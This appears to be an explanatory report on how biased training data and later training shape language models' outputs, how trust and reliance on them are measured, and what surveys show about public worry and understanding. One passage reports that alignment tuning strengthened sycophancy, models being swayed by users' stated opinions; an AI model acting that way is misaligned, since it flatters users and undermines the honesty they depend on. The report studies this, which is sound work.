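# Worry about biased training data, understanding of how language models work, and trust in them

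## How language models learn from data, and how trust in them is measured

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The training data, which are everything a model learns from, include that text, example answers, and people's ratings of the model's replies. People produced most of this material, and it contains their prejudices and omissions. Many people say they worry that AI is biased, and few can describe how a language model produces an answer. Research can test whether this worry, or a better understanding of the models, changes how much people trust these programs and act on their answers. The relevant studies use both "bias" and "trust" in more than one sense.

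Dataset bias is a systematic skew in the training data, such as groups or views that are missing, over-represented or shown in a distorted way. Output bias is a systematic skew in what a model says or decides, whatever its cause. Dataset bias often leads to output bias, but either can occur without the other. We can see why by following one sentence, "The nurse said she was tired," through the making of a model.

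### Learning from text

A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "The nurse said", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text continues with "she". If the model gave "she" a probability of 0.5, its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be 0.11. The training software then shifts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the penalty, and moves on to the next token. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation of how language continues in a given context rather than a store of ready-made replies. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model does not keep learning as people chat with it.

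The penalty explains why a skew in the text carries over to the model. Suppose that nine in ten sentences with this opening continue with "she" and one in ten with "he". A model then gets the lowest average penalty by assigning "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.1. A model that assigned the two pronouns equal probabilities would predict this text less well, so training would move it toward the skew.

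Training text can be skewed in many ways, and *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Some groups appear too rarely or mostly in a few roles, such as women in caregiving and men in science and leadership. Text that comes mainly from Western countries or from earlier decades reflects the norms of those places and times. Developers' choices about which sources to include or filter out also matter, because web forums differ a good deal from academic papers. Even splitting text into tokens has an effect, because it tends to break rarer words and names into more pieces.

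*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) offers an unusually clear case of bias because age can be checked against data from outside the web. US census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Yet women appeared younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from the web, and nine language models trained on web text also associated women with youth. When the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for named applicants, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. They used GPT-4o mini in June 2024, so the figures are now out of date. The study also did not trace the bias in the models' output to the similar bias on the web.

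Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved stages of open models on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one the reverse, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall preference. In the small model OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most sharply within the first 7 percent of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training changed the overall scores little. The stereotyped preference also tended to be stronger in pairs whose stereotyped wording was relatively common in the training text. For stereotypes of this kind, the popular suspicion of the data therefore looks well founded. Cleaning the data is difficult, though. Models trained without text from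 the forum site Reddit had gender scores nearer 50 percent, but their race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests used.

### Learning from examples and ratings

A newly pretrained model does little reliably except continue text. Given "Write a sentence about a nurse", it may continue with "Write a sentence about a doctor", as a page of school exercises would. To turn it into an assistant, developers use supervised fine-tuning: they collect requests paired with good answers and run the same next-word training on them. If the writers of the examples always make the nurse "she", or always "they", the model learns that habit along with the format. Lin stresses that this training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The model was not neutral before fine-tuning either, because the original text had its own slant.

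Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, counted political documents at each stage of training for OLMo 3, a model with published training data. The main body of pretraining text had 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Among the example answers, the ratio was 6.28 to 1, though under 3 percent of those documents were political, compared with 6 percent in the pretraining text. Across the models they studied, the stances in the training data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88 over eight policy areas. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before it was trained on any example answers. These figures show that the data and the answers lean the same way, but they cannot show that different examples would have produced different answers.

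Next, a person compares two replies to the same request, such as "The nurse said she was tired" and "The nurse said they were tired", and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the marked pairs.

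Training on human feedback depends heavily on who rates the responses. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly, and some systematically gave higher scores to harmful stereotypes. Raters also share weaknesses whatever their background. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites work in which raters gave too little weight to factual errors and too much to assertive wording. The conditions in which people rate may also matter, though *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents this only as a plausible and testable source of distortion.

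Ratings do not always change a model much. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models through both training steps and found that the example answers set their values, while widely used preference data changed those values very little. The two replies in each pair expressed much the same values, so the models could learn little from which one was preferred. Pairs built to differ sharply in values could override those learned from the examples.

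### What the operator adds

The company that builds a product around a model is called the operator. It usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see. A line such as "Use 'they' for anyone whose sex is not stated" would change the sentence about the nurse without changing any of the model's weights.

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters where a model is told which group a person belongs to. They gave six commercial models this information for 50 groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six showed more bias in their descriptions of demographic groups when the information was in the system prompt. When the models ranked groups to receive a resource, placing the information in the system prompt could also move the ranking further from the one the model gave without group information.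 Each model had the same training data in both conditions, so a difference in training data cannot explain the result.

Operators can also filter what a model writes. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with freely available weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Training after pretraining also built refusals into the weights, and outside groups have since reduced these refusals by retraining the model on factual answers. A user who saw a refusal in the app could not tell whether the filters or the training had produced it.

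### A measured bias and its possible causes

Current models do show bias, though not always the kind people expect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models screen applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates with the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but gave one candidate in each pair a name distinctive of Black Americans and the other a name distinctive of White Americans. The model saw one candidate at a time and replied "yes" or "no" to whether that candidate should get a telephone interview.

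GLM-5.1, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, returned "yes" 1.60 percentage points more often for candidates with Black names than for those with White names. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no reliable gap. The oldest model tested, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. The evidence for the earlier bias towards White names comes from a single model, and asking for a one-word verdict on a bare profile differs considerably from how a firm would use such a tool. Even so, GLM-5.1's 1.6-point gap between candidates who differ only in name is output bias.

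Gao and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining reversed the gap. They did not test this, and companies seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to test it. But a reversal is hard to explain if a model simply mirrors old patterns in its text. If the suggestion is right, part of the skew came from example answers or ratings. That would still be dataset bias in the broad sense, though people usually use the term to mean bias in text from the internet.

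Bias can also arise without a skewed dataset, or grow from a small skew in one. The simplest cause is the rule a product uses to pick words. When writing about a nurse, a model might give "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1, matching the proportions in its training text. If the software draws words at random according to those probabilities, its output keeps the same proportions, but if it always picks the most likely word, it calls every nurse "she".

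The training method also affects how closely a model's answers match the balance of its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven sets of training examples, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and trained three open models on them using five different sequences of methods. On the questions covered in training, every sequence produced models more lopsided than their data. The size of this exaggeration depended more on the method than on the model or the groups compared. It was smallest for sequences that ended with a form of reinforcement learning, and having the model reason before it answered reduced it. A second round of training on evenly balanced example answers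 brought a one-sided model back to the middle, while balanced preference pairs left it nearly where it was.

Comparisons of models before and after their later training support the same conclusion, although they cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), two Qwen 3 models had a larger political tilt after instruction training than before. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines another bias, the tendency to be swayed by hints in the question, such as the user's own opinion. The internal pattern behind this tendency was three to five times as strong in the finished assistants as in the models they were built from.

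This does not contradict the findings of Yahia and colleagues. Their tests compare the probabilities a model gives to ready-made sentences, and the stereotypes of the original training text persist in those probabilities. A hiring verdict or a political opinion is a reply to a request, and later training is meant to change such replies. Someone told only that "the data are biased" therefore learns something true about the model's associations, but not much about which way a given answer will lean.

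### Trust and reliance

Here, trust means a person's stated belief that a system is dependable and their willingness to depend on it. Researchers measure it by asking people, usually with rating scales. Reliance is whether the person accepts the model's answer or acts on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same distinction between attitude and behaviour, and warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system when they should.

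People's stated trust in a language model can differ from how much they rely on its answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust guides the intention to rely on a model, but actual reliance also depends on factors such as saving time and reducing workload. An office worker may therefore paste in a model's summary despite distrusting it, or check every figure despite trusting it.

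Relying less on a language model also does not necessarily mean relying on it well. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, as when lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up, an example mentioned by Ibrahim and colleagues. Under-reliance is rejecting right answers, and appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Three figures describe most of this: the share of right answers a person accepts, the share of wrong answers they accept, and the gap between the two. The gap is 100 percentage points for someone who judges every answer correctly, and zero for someone who accepts or rejects answers without regard to quality, however trusting or suspicious they are.

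In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user accepts some, rejects the rest, and works out the rejected questions alone, getting half of them right. One lesson about AI makes the user more suspicious of every answer, while another teaches the user to spot the answers likely to be wrong.

| | Before any lesson | After a lesson that only breeds distrust | After a lesson that teaches discrimination |
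|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 (95%) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) |
| Gap between the two shares | 15 points | 15 points | 65 points |
| Answers rejected | 8 | 28 | 18 |
| Rejected questions the user then gets right | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Final score | 80 | 74 | 85 |

Both lessons reduce reliance. The user accepts 92 answers at the start, 72 after the lesson in distrust and 82 after the lesson in discrimination. The lesson in distrust lowers the share of wrong answers accepted from 80 to 60 percent, but it lowers the share of right answers accepted by the same 20 points. The user becomes no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and ends with six fewer correct results. Researchers who counted only acceptance would still find this lesson the more powerful of the two, and those who looked only at over-reliance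 would also call it a success.

The loss follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *q* the user's accuracy when working alone, *h* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted. Out of 100 questions, the final score is

100 × [*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)*h* − (1 − *p*)*qf*],

which for this user comes to 50 + 40*h* − 10*f*. If general distrust lowers *h* and *f* by the same amount *d*, the score changes by −100 × *d* × (*p* − *q*), here −100 × 0.2 × 0.3, or six points lost. Blanket suspicion costs accuracy whenever the model is better than the person alone, and pays when the model is worse. Had this user been right nine times in ten alone, the same lesson in distrust would have raised the score by two points. The formula assumes that the user does equally well on every rejected question, which is generous, because questions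 that defeat a model may be hard for people too. It does show why a final score cannot stand in for the two shares: it mixes the user's judgement of the answers with the user's own knowledge of the subject.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure, because someone who already knew the answer can "accept" the model's matching answer without relying on it. Many experiments therefore ask for the participant's own answer first, then show the model's, then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four outcomes that matter when only one of the two initial answers is right. If the model is right, the person either correctly switches to its answer or wrongly keeps their own. If the model is wrong, the person either correctly keeps their own answer or over-relies on the model by switching.

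*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two resulting ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the model's answer, among those where the model was right and they were initially wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer, among those where they were initially right and the model was wrong. In another invented example, the model is right and the user initially wrong in 30 cases, and the reverse is true in 10. If the user switches in 24 of the 30 cases and keeps their own answer in 4 of the 10, relative AI reliance is 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 0.4. The overall switching rate, 30 out of 40, doesn't show that the user followed wrong advice in 6 of the 10 cases where they had been right.

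Studies differ in how they measure appropriate reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, chosen because they measured it in some form. Of these, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Twenty tested lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks that meant little to them, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

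Trust is harder to measure in a conversation than in a quiz. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a reply may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, that a model's early suggestion can shape everything a user asks afterwards, and that advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked against an answer key. They propose measuring how much of the model's text users keep in their own writing, whether users open the sources, and whether they got what they wanted, if necessary by checking weeks later. The shares of right and wrong answers that users accept are easiest to measure for factual questions with known answers, and are less informative about a long conversation on whether to leave a job.

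## Opinion surveys on bias and trust

Opinion surveys can measure stated trust in AI and reported use of it, but not how well people rely on it. They also measure how many people worry about bias, though the figure depends heavily on the question. In the United Kingdom, half of adults ticked bias on a list of possible problems with language models. In the United States, only 7 percent gave it as their main worry when a pollster asked them to explain in their own words how AI is unsafe. Chatbot use has risen fast, but people's opinion of AI has not improved.

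### Three different worries

People who call AI biased may mean that it treats some groups unfairly or that it favors one political side. These worries are easy to confuse with a third, about how companies obtained their training data, because all three involve data.

The worry about unfair treatment is older than today's chatbots. *How do people feel about AI?*, a survey report from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, cites two cases from 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis software classified white men more accurately than darker-skinned women, and Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that disadvantaged women.

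Political slant drew wide attention in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical people and it showed German soldiers of the 1940s and American founders, among others, as people of colour. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. It explained that the errors came from its own tuning, which was meant to show a range of people but didn't allow for requests where a range made no sense.

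An American executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", used pictures of this kind as an example. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write those requirements into their contracts. The order covers only government purchases, so companies may still sell other products to the public. Critics objected that a government that judges neutrality can push models towards its own views.

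Some of the largest figures are for worry about how companies obtain data. Verasight's *People worry about ethics in AI training data* reports that 77 percent of 1,509 US adults surveyed from 30 July to 4 August 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "Ethical sourcing of AI training data". That wording suggests consent, payment and copyright more than skewed content. A company could license every page it used and still train a model on text in which every nurse is a woman, or it could use a balanced collection without permission. The 77 percent combines about 48 percent who were very or extremely concerned with 29 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 10 percent said they were unfamiliar with the topic.

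In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, half of respondents ticked "Be biased because of the data it is trained on" as a concern about language models, and 45 percent ticked a separate entry on copyright. In another question, 83 percent were concerned about public bodies sharing people's data with private companies to train AI.

### Where bias ranks among people's worries

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. For each of eight uses of AI, respondents could select any number of concerns from a list. Bias was the second most commonly selected concern about language models, after people losing their problem-solving and critical thinking skills.

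Between April and August 2025, the American polling company Civiqs asked people, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It sorted 4,565 typed answers into eleven themes, and bias came ninth (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. It asked those who do not use chatbots how much each of five reasons explained why they don't. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact wording and results.

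| Worry | UK adults, 2024: ticked on a list about language models | US voters, 2025: main worry about AI safety, in their own words | US adults who do not use chatbots, 2026: a "major reason" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of thinking skills, or dependence | 66% | 11% | not offered |
| Bias | 50% | 7% | not offered |
| Harmful content, or misuse by bad actors | 47% | 14% | not offered |
| Copyright | 45% | no such theme | not offered |
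| Job losses | 42% | 9% | not offered |
| Privacy and personal data | 40% | 7% | 54% |
| Wrong answers or misinformation | not offered | 21% | 45% |

The columns differ in country, subject and method, so the percentages are not comparable across a row. A list reminds people of problems they might not have thought of, and letting them tick several raises every figure. The order within a column is more informative, but it depends on which options the pollster included. The UK list for language models had no entry for wrong answers, and Pew did not include bias among the reasons it offered non-users, so we can't use either survey to rank bias against inaccuracy. The American open answers do allow that comparison, and people mentioned errors and misinformation three times as often as bias. They mentioned jobs slightly more often than bias, and privacy equally often.

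The 7 percent probably undercounts the people who worry about bias. Civiqs put each person under the one concern they expressed most strongly, so someone who wrote mainly about errors and briefly mentioned prejudice counted only under errors. Many of the people who complained of misinformation also worried about training data. They wrote "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a model trained on unreliable sources will repeat what those sources contain.

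Those who did complain mainly of bias often meant political bias, and these complaints came from both sides of American politics. Many thought that programmers put their own views into the product, on purpose or without noticing, while others blamed the training data. The UK question could not distinguish between these explanations because its wording already named the data as the cause. Respondents who blamed the company's instructions to the model, or the people who rate its answers, had no better option to choose.

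Bias may also rank low because users seldom see it. *Close encounters of the AI kind*, from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future research centre, surveyed 500 American users of language models in January 2025. Seventy percent were satisfied with the models' accuracy and 59 percent with their fairness. Dissatisfaction was about equally common, at 21 percent for accuracy and 18 percent for fairness. The main difference was in the share who did not know, which was 9 percent for accuracy and 23 percent for fairness. A user sent to a closed restaurant by a chatbot discovers the mistake on arrival, but when a model favours some names over others, each applicant's answer looks reasonable on its own. Gao and colleagues needed thousands of matched pairs to detect the difference.

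### Bias compared with what

People can also believe that AI is biased and that people are worse. Each year the polling company Ipsos asks respondents in about thirty countries whether they trust AI "to not discriminate or show bias toward any group of people". It also asks them the same question about people, as a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows. In the 2025 wave, 54 percent trusted AI not to discriminate and 45 percent trusted people, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, which inflates both figures, so the nine-point gap is more informative than either level. Britons are more doubtful, and only 38 percent trusted AI on this point in the 2026 wave, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

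The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same preference for machines in specific decisions. For AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, 44 percent of respondents expected it to discriminate less than banking professionals, and 16 percent expected it to discriminate more. For welfare claims, the figures were 39 and 14 percent. Respondents could tick both a benefit and a concern, but few seem to have thought AI would be more biased than people. Someone who expects AI to discriminate less might well prefer its decision while agreeing that its data are biased.

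Doubts about fairness show up in general measures of trust. In *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 65 percent of respondents believed that AI systems are technically able to give accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 percent believed that they are safe and ethically sound, which included being fair. Because the second measure also covers security, privacy and harm, it is unclear how much of the 13-point difference comes from bias. Respondents were about as willing to trust AI for human resources (42 percent), where discrimination is an obvious risk, as generative AI (44 percent).

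In the same study, which surveyed over 48,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025, 46 percent were willing overall when asked, "How willing are you to trust AI". Melbourne Business School's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), described more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI". That figure counts undecided people as unwilling, because it adds the 19 percent who were neither willing nor unwilling to the 35 percent who were unwilling.

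### Differences by race, gender, age and party

In the UK, groups that biased systems have harmed are more worried than the public about some uses of AI, but more likely to think language models beneficial. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 57 percent of Black respondents and 52 percent of Asian respondents were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 39 percent of the public. It also found that 71 percent of Black respondents were concerned about AI that decides who qualifies for welfare, compared with 59 percent of the public. Yet 80 percent of both Black and Asian respondents thought language models beneficial, compared with 63 percent of the public. The survey had only 198 Black respondents, so its figures for them could easily be several points out, but the contrast between their views of facial recognition and language models is far larger than that.

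Black Americans are not unusually pessimistic about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Pew survey from February 2026, in which 35 percent of Black adults expected AI to affect society badly over the next twenty years, compared with 36 percent of Hispanic adults, 43 percent of White adults and 24 percent of Asian adults. Asian adults were also the most likely to use chatbots, at 70 percent, compared with 46 to 49 percent in the other three groups. The question covered every effect of AI on society, so a person could fear discrimination and still expect AI to do more good than harm.

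Women are more negative about AI than men. A third of American women expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 17 percent for the better, while men were almost evenly split. In the Civiqs poll, 70 percent of women and 61 percent of men did not trust AI to be safe. Even so, women have nearly caught up with men in trying chatbots. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to say they had used one, but by 2026 men and women were nearly level, at 50 and 47 percent, though men still use them more often.

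Young American adults use chatbots more than older ones, yet they are also more likely to expect AI to harm society. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, and 48 percent of that age group expect harm. Among those aged 65 and over, 23 percent use chatbots and 35 percent expect harm, though this group is much more likely to be unsure. According to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 across 32 countries are the most likely to be nervous about AI, at 52 percent, and also the most likely to be excited about it, at 56 percent.

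Republicans and Democrats in the United States are about equally likely to use chatbots (49 percent and 50 percent). They also differ little on safety, with 62 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats telling Civiqs they did not trust it. The parties differ more over the institutions in charge. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74 percent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so these answers probably reflect opinions of the government as much as opinions of AI. The parties have also diverged on AI companies since 2024, and 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans now lack confidence that the companies will act responsibly.

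These breakdowns all describe worry about AI as a whole or about one of its uses, not about dataset bias itself. A group's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to what it thinks of the training data.

### Use has risen while concern has stayed high

In August 2024, 33 percent of US adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. By February 2026, 49 percent said they use one. Pew had changed its question from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use". More people should have said yes to the older wording, since it included anyone who had tried a chatbot once and given up. However, Pew asked the 2024 question only of people who had heard of chatbots, and counted everyone else as not having used one. These changes make the exact size of the increase uncertain, but they can hardly account for 16 points. Reported use of ChatGPT alone rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026, with a similar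 change of wording.

Concern about AI rose or held steady over these years. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults in June 2025 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The share who lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59 percent in both 2024 and 2026. Civiqs, which polls daily, found that between April and August 2025 the share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose by two points, while the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on the world rose from 43 to 49 percent.

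Surveys in other countries offer some support. Ipsos finds that attitudes across the countries it surveys jumped between 2022 and 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. In Britain, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about six uses of AI in both 2022–23 and late 2024. Concern about all six grew, while the share who saw benefits stayed about the same. The institute surveyed different people each time and added Northern Ireland in the second survey, so it treats the comparison only as a sign of a trend.

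Worry about AI and use of it can rise together, partly because people often worry about effects other than those on their own use. A person may fear for jobs, or for other people's ability to think, and still see no reason to stop using AI to write emails. More Americans expect AI to harm society (40 percent) than to harm their own lives (31 percent). Among chatbot users in Pew Research Center's survey, 61 percent said that chatbots help them to be productive and 58 percent that they help them to be informed. About one in ten said that chatbots hurt them in either respect.

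People also sometimes use AI without deciding to. Sixty percent of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49 percent use chatbots, so at least 11 percent read the summaries but say they don't use chatbots. Someone who avoids ChatGPT out of distrust may still read a language model's answers every day.

Distrust seems to matter to people who don't use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 45 percent of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason and another 30 percent as a minor one. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60 percent. People are not always good judges of their own reasons, especially for not doing something. Someone who has never had a use for a chatbot can truthfully report distrust too, but might still not use one if every answer were right.

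### Why a survey cannot show that worry causes distrust

People who trust AI more use it more. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the Civiqs poll, 72 percent of people who used AI daily in their personal lives called it a good thing, compared with 22 percent of those who did not use it. Civiqs points out that polling cannot show whether using AI makes people view it more favourably, whether people who already view it favourably use it more, or whether something else explains both.

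The same difficulty applies to worry about bias. If people who tick "biased" on a list of criticisms trust AI less, the worry may have lowered their trust, or people who already dislike AI may tick every criticism on the list. General dislike of AI can produce a convincing correlation between worry about bias and low trust even when the worry has no effect on trust.

In an invented survey of 100 sceptics and 100 enthusiasts, 80 sceptics and 40 enthusiasts tick bias as a concern. Within each group, people who tick bias are as likely to trust AI as those who don't, at 20 percent for sceptics and 60 percent for enthusiasts.

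| | Ticked bias | Of these, trust AI | Did not tick bias | Of these, trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sceptics | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| 100 enthusiasts | 40 | 24 (60%) | 60 | 36 (60%) |
| All 200 | 120 | 40 (33%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

A pollster who saw only the bottom row would find worried people 17 points less likely to trust AI, even though removing the worry would change nobody's trust. Researchers can compare people with the same general attitude only if they have measured that attitude. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this kind of adjustment for age, education, income and views of technology when it studied who sees more benefit than harm.

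Comparing groups does not solve the problem, because it can give the opposite result from comparing individuals. Young Americans are gloomier about AI than older ones and more likely to use it, which would suggest that people who use AI more also worry more. But when Civiqs compared individuals by how often they use AI, the heaviest users were the most optimistic. Both results can be true, since young people have reasons to use chatbots besides optimism, such as coursework and office jobs.

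Surveys of users, such as Elon University's, miss anyone who gave up on language models because they seemed unfair. This can make users look more satisfied than the full group of people who have tried one. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would identify those who stop using the models and show whether their worry came before their distrust, though it could not rule out that something else, such as a bad experience at work or a news story about job losses, had caused both.

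These surveys also don't observe reliance. The Melbourne researchers use that word for people's willingness to rely on an AI system's output, which counts as trust here. The closest to a report of over-reliance comes from Imagining the Digital Future, where 23 percent of 261 users said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information from a model. That figure leaves out errors users never noticed and right answers that more suspicious users rejected. To find out whether worry about bias changes how many wrong answers people accept or how many right ones they reject, researchers have to make a randomly chosen group worry and then observe what everyone does with the model's answers. Some experiments do this with warnings about bias or with answers that seem politically slanted.

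## Interviews and knowledge tests on what people think a language model does

Most people know what a chatbot is for but not how it produces an answer. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the data they released. Eighty-six percent knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Asked what a chatbot does to respond to a question, 45 percent said it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28 percent said it guesses which words should come next, 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a person writes each answer.

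The four shares add up to 100 percent, so respondents probably had no "don't know" option. If everyone had guessed at random, each answer would have received about 25 percent. Many of the 28 percent who chose the right answer may therefore have guessed, but random guessing can't explain why so many people chose the database.

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, whether or not it is correct. Researchers also use the term "folk theories" for explanations that people put together informally. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, held focus groups and found that people build theories of chatbots from terms such as "machine learning", from their own use, and from comparisons with familiar objects. People then use these theories to decide how to use a chatbot. The theories can also affect what people think could go wrong with an answer and where they think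 bias could enter.

### A search engine or a database

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews about privacy with 19 ChatGPT users, who were asked to describe or draw what happened to their messages. Eight described a "super searcher", which picks out keywords, searches the internet or a database copied from it, and combines what it finds. Some of these eight thought hand-written rules or human staff helped. Four had only a vague idea, and one of them called it "some kinds of magic". Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a single trained model that produces a reply word by word.

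People who use Google know that a search can turn up a bad page, but a database of exact answers sounds more dependable, as if somebody had checked them. Mishra suggests that people who think a chatbot retrieves its answers from such a database will trust it too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. That is plausible, though he does not compare how much people who gave different answers trust chatbots.

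Only 51 percent in the same survey knew that an AI "hallucination" is something the program makes up. Another 21 percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Some of those who answered wrongly may know that chatbots make things up but not know the term.

Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief that they look up answers in a database. Among regular users, 27 percent chose the next-word answer and 44 percent chose the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. This isn't surprising, because users type a question and get an answer whether the model looks it up or predicts it word by word.

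The idea that a language model works like a search engine has also become less wrong, because many products now let a model search the web and add the pages to the text it works from. Lin cites a test in which this kind of addition improved GPT-4's accuracy on questions about current facts by 32.6 to 49.0 percent. The model still writes its reply token by token and can misreport a page it has just retrieved. Someone who pictures a search engine may therefore be right about where the information came from but wrong to assume that the reply matches it.

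The 2023 interviews did not ask where bias comes from, so the link between these pictures and bias is partly inference. Someone who pictures a search engine would look for bias in web pages or in how the program ranks them, while someone who pictures a database would suspect whoever filled it. In the American survey, only 39 percent chose the best answer, that AI learned to write from huge amounts of text. 33 percent thought it learned from rules written by programmers, and 23 percent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. These last two beliefs fit the complaint, common in Civiqs' open answers, that programmers put their own views into the product. The option about typed answers is partly right, because developers do train models on example answers.

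### A mind

Chatbots reply in ordinary conversation, which encourages people to treat them as minds. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* notes that this can happen after only a few natural-sounding replies.

People who see a mind in a language model may react differently to its mistakes. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical answers. People with a background in computer science, or much experience of language models, treated such an answer as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord, found the answer uncanny, and came away with a general fear and distrust of AI.

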